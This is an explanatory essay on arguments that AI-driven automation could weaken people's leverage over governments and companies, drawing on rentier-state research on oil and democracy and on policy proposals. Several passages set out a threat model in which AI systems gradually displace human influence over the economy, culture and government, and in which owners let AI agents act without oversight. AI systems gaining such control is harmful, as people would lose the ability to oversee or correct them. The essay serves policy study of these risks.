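Some historical evidence suggests that rulers share power with people they need. Drago and Laine give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Once iron could equip whole armies of foot soldiers, power spread more widely. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people largely because they needed their taxes and military service.

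But being needed does not always protect people. American planters needed the work of enslaved people and used violence to get it. When the Black Death made workers scarce, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. Being needed helps workers only when they are also free to refuse the work. If machines did the work instead, those in power would lose one reason to treat people well, but they would also no longer need to mistreat people to get their labour.

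Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step. Optimists can accept that being needed is one reason people are treated well and still think other reasons would be enough.

### Selfish incentives or unplanned drift

Drago and Laine focus on the incentives of those in power. Parents might always prefer a human teacher, but a government that did not need educated workers would have no economic reason to pay for schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. If taxes on AI companies supplied as large a share as oil does in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%), Drago and Laine would take that as a sign that governments had begun to lose their economic reason to invest in people.

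Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of society without anyone seizing it. People influence society deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, but they also influence it without trying, because every institution runs on human work and thought. About 60% of American output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses mostly produce what people want. If AI systems did the work and made more of the buying decisions, production could gradually shift away from what people want.

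Culture could drift in a similar way. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. Machines that created and spread ideas could keep such a belief in circulation however much it harmed people. In government, a well-meaning minister might depend on AI to explain the existing law, draft its replacement and carry it out. Elections would continue but have less and less effect.

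The two accounts call for different remedies. If selfish rulers are the problem, voters could solve much of it by choosing better ones or limiting their power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that good rulers could lose control as well. They also doubt that a healthy institution would rescue a failing one. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can use the profits to lobby against any law that would protect those workers.

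*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That is a large assumption if the process is gradual, because people would still have jobs and votes for years and could use them to interrupt it, though they might not want to. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages could bring rapid growth, less crime and better public services, and few voters would try to stop a change that was making them richer.

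### What oil does to governments

The closest existing test of the argument is the rentier state, which lives on income from resources and does not depend on taxing its people's work. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars of the Middle East proposed that such governments are less accountable because they do not have to ask their people for money.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this idea in 2001 with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He estimated that oil lowers the score of a country as dependent on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Farm exports, which employ more people and are harder for governments to raise money from, had no such effect. We would expect this if governments answer to the people whose work they need.

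The same analysis gave much weaker support to the idea that taxes explain the effect. When Ross accounted for the share of government revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil fell by only 17%. Military spending explained about 6% of the effect. Most of the link between oil and autocracy therefore had some other explanation.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the link between oil and autocracy in 2011. They pointed out that oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways that researchers cannot measure. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Portugal, for example, but its history might have made it so even without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether each became more autocratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and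 in many of their tests greater reliance went with slightly more democracy. Ross himself had found in 2001 that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself.

Comparing a country with itself over time removes the influence of anything about it that never changes, but it can miss the effect of oil. A country that had both oil and an autocratic government throughout the period contributes almost nothing to the result, even if oil kept the government in power. Data covering a long period can also hide a recent change. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that the effect seems to have appeared only after the 1970s, and that several newer studies find it within countries too. He and Jørgen Andersen suggested that earlier rulers had less oil money to spend because foreign companies took much of the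 profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Researchers have not agreed on this explanation.

On balance, the evidence supports Ross's claim that oil tends to reduce democracy. According to his review, no country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960, and a statistical summary of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduces democracy. But the effect is not universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it.

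Oil mainly helps existing autocracies survive, and there is much less evidence that it destroys democracies. If machine wealth had the same effect, people already living under dictators would be in the most danger.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Even among autocracies, oil money has had very different results. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor when new autocrats took over in the 1970s, and both later received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

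Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats each ruler faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south and used oil money to win people over. This supports the part of the argument about consent, since he spent the money on people who could have overthrown him. Drago and Laine doubt that such a bargain would last in a society run by machines. A ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones could detect a revolt early and put it down without needing soldiers who might change sides.

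Norway did better than either because it had strong institutions before it found oil. When it discovered large oil fields in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. The state saved much of the oil income in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

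Ross's 2001 estimates also suggest that richer countries have less to fear. They predict the following effects of a discovery worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people that had no oil before:

| Yearly income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

This pattern follows partly from how Ross built the model. Ross measures oil as a share of the economy, and $10 billion of oil is a smaller share of a richer economy. The table is therefore weak evidence that wealth or good institutions protect a democracy. It also gives little reason to feel reassured about AI, which could come to dominate rich economies as thoroughly as oil dominates Kuwait's.

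Norway still needs its people. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians teach the children, treat the sick and run the ministries. Even the Gulf states need workers, although most of theirs are foreigners. Rentier states show what can happen when a government depends less on its people's taxes, but no state has ever managed without human soldiers, officials and workers. If one did, its people could lose far more leverage over their government than oil has ever caused people to lose.

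### Would rights last?

Norway's experience suggests that established rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. Many rich countries have replaced mass armies with small professional ones, yet none took the vote away from the men they no longer needed as soldiers. In a democracy, voters would also keep some leverage after losing their jobs, because they elect the people who control the police and the army.

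But rights last only if enough people are willing and able to defend them together. Scholars of Algeria, Iran and Iraq have argued that oil money helped governments there prevent independent associations from forming, or replace them with official ones. The statistical evidence for this is thin, because nobody had good data on associations across many countries. If the argument is right, social cohesion helps protect people from their rulers. If unions and professional bodies disappeared along with jobs, a society could keep an excellent constitution but have few organisations able to resist a government that ignored it.

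### Would generosity be cheap?

Great wealth would make it easier to look after people. Suppose a country produces $20,000 a year per person, of which $12,000 reaches ordinary people. If machines raise production a hundredfold, to $2 million per person, their owners could give everyone $20,000 a year with just 1% of it. Most people would be better off, even though the owners kept 99%.

Competition would not quickly rule out giving people a small share. Suppose that a machine economy grows by 50% a year if it reinvests everything it produces. If it gives 1% to people, it grows by 49.5% a year, and after 20 years it is only about 6% smaller than a rival that gives nothing. If it gives 20%, it grows by 40% a year and ends up a quarter of the rival's size. The fourth step of the argument is therefore a much stronger objection to equal shares than to a modest income for everyone.

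Drago and Laine reply that greed and rivalry between states do not stop at any level of wealth, and that tensions between countries have grown even though the world is richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues add that machines need land, energy and raw materials, just as people do. If data centres outbid farms for land and electricity, $20,000 might buy much less food than it does now. People in the example also have no say in how much they get. The allowance could keep them comfortable for generations, but the owners would still be free to stop it.

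### Do people care for those who are no use to them?

Those in power might also look after people out of ordinary decency. Governments already support people who are too ill or disabled ever to work, and few voters ask what the state gets in return. However, the taxpayers who fund this support might one day need it themselves, and most have relatives who do. The few people who controlled the machines would not expect to need it.

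Foreign aid is a harsher comparison, because it goes mostly to people who cannot vote in the country that pays. In 2024 rich donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income, and the United States and several others made deep cuts the following year. In the example above, that share would come to about $6,700 per person, a little over half of what people had before the machines. Rulers would probably be more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners, at least while they still saw those citizens as fellow members of their country. People in countries without advanced AI would have less reason to expect support.

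Kulveit and colleagues compare people, in the worst case, to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. Pets are just as powerless, but many live very well. Owners treat the two differently only because they want different things from them, and it would be uncomfortable for people to depend in the same way on what those in charge want.

### Acting while people are still needed

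Kindness, and generosity that costs the giver little, could still help people after their work had lost its value, because neither depends on bargaining power. But ownership must be spread before then. Workers can now demand shares in automated companies because those companies and their governments still need them, while later they could only ask. New constitutional rights, and basic freedoms in countries that lack them, must also be won while people are still needed.

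Drago and Laine want governments to prepare a fund that would own part of every highly automated company and pay a fixed percentage directly to citizens. They also suggest a constitutional duty to meet everyone's basic needs. Under these measures, people would have support that they owned or could claim in court, instead of an allowance.

Such claims are only as strong as the institutions behind them. In 2016 the governor of Alaska vetoed about half of the money for that year's oil dividend, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund but not the yearly payment. Writing the payment into the constitution would have made it safer, but a ruler who did not need the public could still amend a constitution or ignore a court.

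For Kulveit and colleagues, the deeper problem with relying on the state is that the state would gain power over people. Taxpayers have some power over a government because it needs their money, but if it collected the wealth from machines and handed it out, people would depend on it instead. Paying people directly from shares they own would reduce this danger, but a government would still have to enforce their ownership.

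This is why Drago and Laine do not rely on redistribution alone. They want developers to build tools that make people more productive, so that states and companies keep needing people for as long as possible. They admit this would not work forever. In the longer run, they imagine everyone having AI agents that follow their owner's judgment and tastes and earn money for the owner. The state would tax the owner's income and so still depend on its citizens for revenue.

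That last step is less convincing. If an agent no longer needed its owner's judgment, the owner would contribute only a legal title, and the state could tax or seize the agent directly. Owners would also be tempted to give up control, because one who checked every decision would earn less than one who let the agent act alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to wear away human influence. Personal agents are therefore best seen as another way of spreading ownership, and like the others they need strong courts.

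For that reason Drago and Laine also propose reforms to government itself:

- stricter rules on campaign money and corruption
- courts and legislatures that work fast enough to check a government using AI
- a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards

Drago and Laine reject the idea of putting one authority in charge of all advanced AI for safety's sake, because it would control most of the economy and nobody could force it to give up that power. But spreading powerful AI widely could help terrorists or criminals, so they want governments to invest heavily in defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Without those defences, a single disaster could persuade voters to accept central control of AI.

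Kulveit and colleagues are more cautious and write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They suggest measuring it first. Governments could track the share of output that AI produces, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch still comes from other people. These figures would give voters some warning while they could still act on it. They would be most useful early on, since a government that already depended on machines for its revenue and security would have little reason to publish them.
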